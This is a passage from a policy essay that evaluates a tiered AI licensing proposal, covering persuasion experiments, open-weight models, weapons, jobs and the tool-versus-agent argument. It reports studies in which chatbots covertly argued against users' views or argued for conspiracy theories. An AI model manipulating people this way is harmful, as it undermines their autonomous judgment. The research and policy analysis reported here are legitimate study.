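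Agreement is harder to reach on novel weapons. Anthropic has acknowledged that its wording, read literally, already applies to Opus 4.7 and "many models", and it seems to regard the wording as a poor proxy for the risk. A company can interpret its own policy loosely, but if a legislature copied that wording into a statute, a court might have to enforce it against products already on sale. Each ability on a legal list would need a definition, a pass mark and a secure set of test tasks.

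Ordinary advice can also cause harm when many people follow it. If 10 million savers ask the same chatbot about a falling fund, and one in ten sells because it recommends selling, a million people make the same trade within days, though the software itself took no action. Financial regulation and consumer law cover some such cases, but they mostly deal with one adviser and one client at a time.

Aguirre's idea of human control is stricter than the autonomy test. *Keep the Future Human* calls for people to be deeply involved in what a system does and not to delegate important decisions to it. A regulator could assess this by measuring how often users follow a system's advice without checking it. But a tier based on this measure would depend on users' habits, which differ between customers and change over time, so the measure would work better as a licence condition for a few high-stakes uses.

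### Persuasion without action

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

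The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

| Persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
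| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters lost even though they had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. They matched it only when the researchers slowed it to a human pace, with messages of about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words at once. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

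In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither group's effect on a new donation was detectable.

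*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups over eight weeks. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved answers to a yes-or-no question by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved them by 21.

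These results are compatible because an AI is very persuasive once someone agrees to argue with it, but most people don't spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot outside a paid study. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of such effects outside studies. The evidence is still early, though. The covert experiment tested one policy, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns that have begun using AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them. Even a one-point effect among 100 million users would amount to a million people, if it held for all of them.

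A chatbot without tools would be in RT-2 if it were expert in enough fields, but it can be persuasive without that expertise. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites earlier research in which open models with only 7 billion parameters, which would be in RT-1, were more persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models.

Aguirre leaves this gap knowingly. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he lists personalised persuasion among the threats that would remain even if governments stopped AGI. He would rely on laws about privacy, data and manipulation, and on "loyal" assistants that must put their users' interests first. The EU's AI Act already bans some harmful manipulation and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

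Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may reduce its influence more than disclosing that it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Labeling the chatbot as AI had little effect, but telling people that it intended to persuade them reduced persuasion on every issue, by at least 2 points. Requiring accuracy may also help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could shift belief substantially in either direction, but instructing them to use only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for conspiracies.

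Both repairs could apply to any chatbot used for campaigning, whatever its tier. This use-based trigger would add one duty without changing the count. Honest campaigns would comply, but covert ones running an open model on their own computers would not, and an inspector would have trouble finding them.

### Models that nobody can recall

*Keep the Future Human* gives open-weight models no exemption, but a model's tier reflects only what it could do when it was tested. If a better scaffold appears later, as one did for Opus 4.5, a regulator can reclassify a closed model and order changes, but reclassifying an open-weight model has no effect on copies people have already downloaded.

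The best open models are also only some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is six months and even one country with a capable developer stays outside the scheme, an ability that a licence restricts to a company's interface today could be free to download in half a year. Aguirre expects any ability to spread eventually and wants strict limits on releases until societies have better defences. By contrast, the EU exempts openly released models from some of its duties.

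Many harms don't require a leading model. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given test score had fallen roughly tenfold in a year. He also estimated the computation needed for disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns, modelled on real cases. Ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, would be enough for any one of these campaigns and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Together, the ten chips run at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousandth of Aguirre's reporting threshold.

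The estimate assumes that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these crimes, which Puri acknowledges isn't yet fully proven. Even so, lowering the computation threshold would be a poor fix. Puri also measured ordinary work, such as spam filtering, transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and all of it needed more computation than the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to catch the campaigns would therefore also catch this work.

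Laws against fraud and impersonation already apply to the people who run such campaigns, and Aguirre would also hold developers liable if their systems generate impersonations. For stronger models, a regulator could require a waiting period in which the developer offers the model only through its own interface. It could also add a safety margin by classifying the model as though better scaffolds already existed. The waiting period would slow academic work, which depends heavily on open weights.

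### Weapons

A drone that selects its own targets is autonomous and narrow, so it scores the same as a driverless car. The RT-2 requirement fits weapons badly, because the developer has to show that the risk of major harm is low and a weapon is designed to do harm. A sensible safety case would have to cover unintended harm, such as attacks on civilians or on the army's own troops.

Neither document specifies whether the tiers apply to armed forces. Aguirre criticises the EU's AI Act for exempting military AI, so the omission is probably not deliberate. He also writes that current AI isn't trustworthy or secure enough for weapons and command systems. The compute caps would in principle apply to governments too, because the international agreement behind them would cover every large cluster.

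The laws of war apply to any weapon, but they don't require a licence from an independent authority. The natural fix is to require a licence based on what a system is used for, because a drone's purpose is much clearer than a chatbot's. Any system that chooses targets would go to a separate reviewer with security clearance. The drawback is that this second regulator would answer to the same government that wanted the weapon, and the public couldn't see most of its decisions.

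### Jobs and concentrated power

The accounting company in the liability example made its agent passive by having a clerk approve every payment. Suppose a customer had ten people processing invoices before it bought the software and kept only one, to click "approve". The other nine lost their jobs to the software, which is an RT-2 product and qualifies for a safe harbour.

Aguirre expects this. He predicts fewer wholesale replacements if governments prevent AGI, but still very large displacement over several years. He cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it can do too much of the work. If the last parts of most jobs to be automated require all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence, the tiers would help prevent the collapse. They would do little for people whose whole job consists of work that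 AI can take over early.

Power can also concentrate without any RT-3 system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying persuasive AI to both sides of a contest could influence the outcome by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Licensing might worsen this concentration, since large companies can more easily afford safety cases and secure closed products.

A licence is the wrong tool for either problem, because a safety reviewer has no good basis for deciding how many clerks a customer may dismiss. Aguirre proposes a basic income or basic assets, payment for the people whose data trained the models, public AI developers, and government funds that own shares in AI companies. Competition and labour law already address some of these issues. The remaining measures don't complicate the tiers, but they require several laws that are harder to pass.

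### What the repairs cost

The original scheme needs three verdicts and two computation figures. Every repair adds to that:

| Repair | Best suited to | Main weakness | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based trigger | Weapons, political campaigns | General models have countless uses, and operators can lie about theirs | A list of uses, each with a definition |
| Test for a dangerous ability | Expert chatbots, virus-related tools | Developers and regulators have no standard pass marks | A secure test for each ability |
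| Lower threshold for a field | Very large biology models | Small tools with good data escape | One number and a definition of the field |

Tests for dangerous abilities catch the most serious cases, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the any-one-of ban. Running all of them on every system would also be pointless, since a driverless car, for example, doesn't need a virology test. Limiting them to general models and to tools trained on sensitive data would avoid most of the unnecessary testing.

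### The complaint that the scheme catches too much

Some critics will object that the scheme also puts harmless systems in strict tiers. MuZero could end up in RT-3 for playing long games, and a driverless car moves up a tier when its driving improves. Ordinary agents are a bigger worry because there are so many of them. An assistant that books train tickets is in RT-3 if it runs on a leading model in an open scaffold, even if its owner uses it for nothing else. Under the February 2025 rules, it would need a mathematical proof that nobody can supply.

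Classifying closed products in the form they are sold solves part of this problem. If the company lets its assistant use only a booking system, and testers can't make it do anything else, the product counts as narrow and leaves RT-3. But small firms often build on models and scaffolds that their customers can modify, and those firms could not leave RT-3 this way.

Caution also prevents some useful research, which is easy to overlook because nobody counts what didn't happen. NTI found in interviews that the safeguards on current models often hinder legitimate biology. A stricter tier for virus-related tools would slow more of this work, including some on vaccines.

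### Whether tools deliver most of the benefit

The Future of Life Institute replies that almost all the benefits people expect from AGI, such as safer roads, better cancer diagnosis, pandemic prevention and education, could come from Tool AI built for specific problems. Aguirre thinks the world "may lose surprisingly little". Some of the most useful systems are narrow and need little computation. AlphaFold, for example, needed only about 1/100,000 as much as GPT-4. He suggests that a developer could use half of a limited amount of computation for general training and half for one field, which might produce a superhuman specialist with ordinary general knowledge.

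Aguirre also argues that waiting, unlike rushing, is reversible. Humanity could build AGI later if it learned how to do so safely, and nearly everyone would still benefit. He admits that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost".

Nobody knows the numbers that determine how large this loss would be. Suppose keeping agents out of medical research delayed treatments that would save a million lives a year by two years. The delay would lead to 2 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would kill 4,000 times as many, so on these figures the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by more than 0.025 percentage points. Someone who thinks the scheme would reduce the risk by less than that can reject it while accepting everything else Aguirre claims.

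The Institute's examples also favour its case. Protein folding had the clear goal and large public collection of known answers that a narrow system needs. Problems without those features may need a general system that can try things, notice what failed and change its approach. RT-2 still allows a general expert that proposes each experiment for a scientist to run, so the restriction would slow this work more than prevent it.

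Speed, however, is much of what people pay for in an AI. A reviewer who needs five minutes to check each piece of an AI's work can approve only 96 in an eight-hour day, no matter how fast the AI is. Hackenburg's slowed-down AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters, and requiring a person to approve every message would slow it in much the same way.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader version of this argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Some people had proposed building AI that only gives information, the way a map program suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern gave two reasons to expect such tools to become agents. Users who let the system act would outcompete those who checked every step, most obviously in fields like trading. A system that could choose its own actions, such as which data to examine or which calculation to run next, would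 also learn more and get better even at answering questions.

Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's argument. Developers now train models to act as agents, experienced users of Claude Code drop approvals more often than beginners, and Aguirre partly accepts the point.

He answers that law can change what is profitable. That is reasonable, because Gwern's argument is about what happens when nobody intervenes. But the intervention has to keep up with the value of autonomy. In the accounting example, if better models raised the autonomous version's revenue by $100 million a year and claims stayed the same, the company would switch back from the passive product to the autonomous one.
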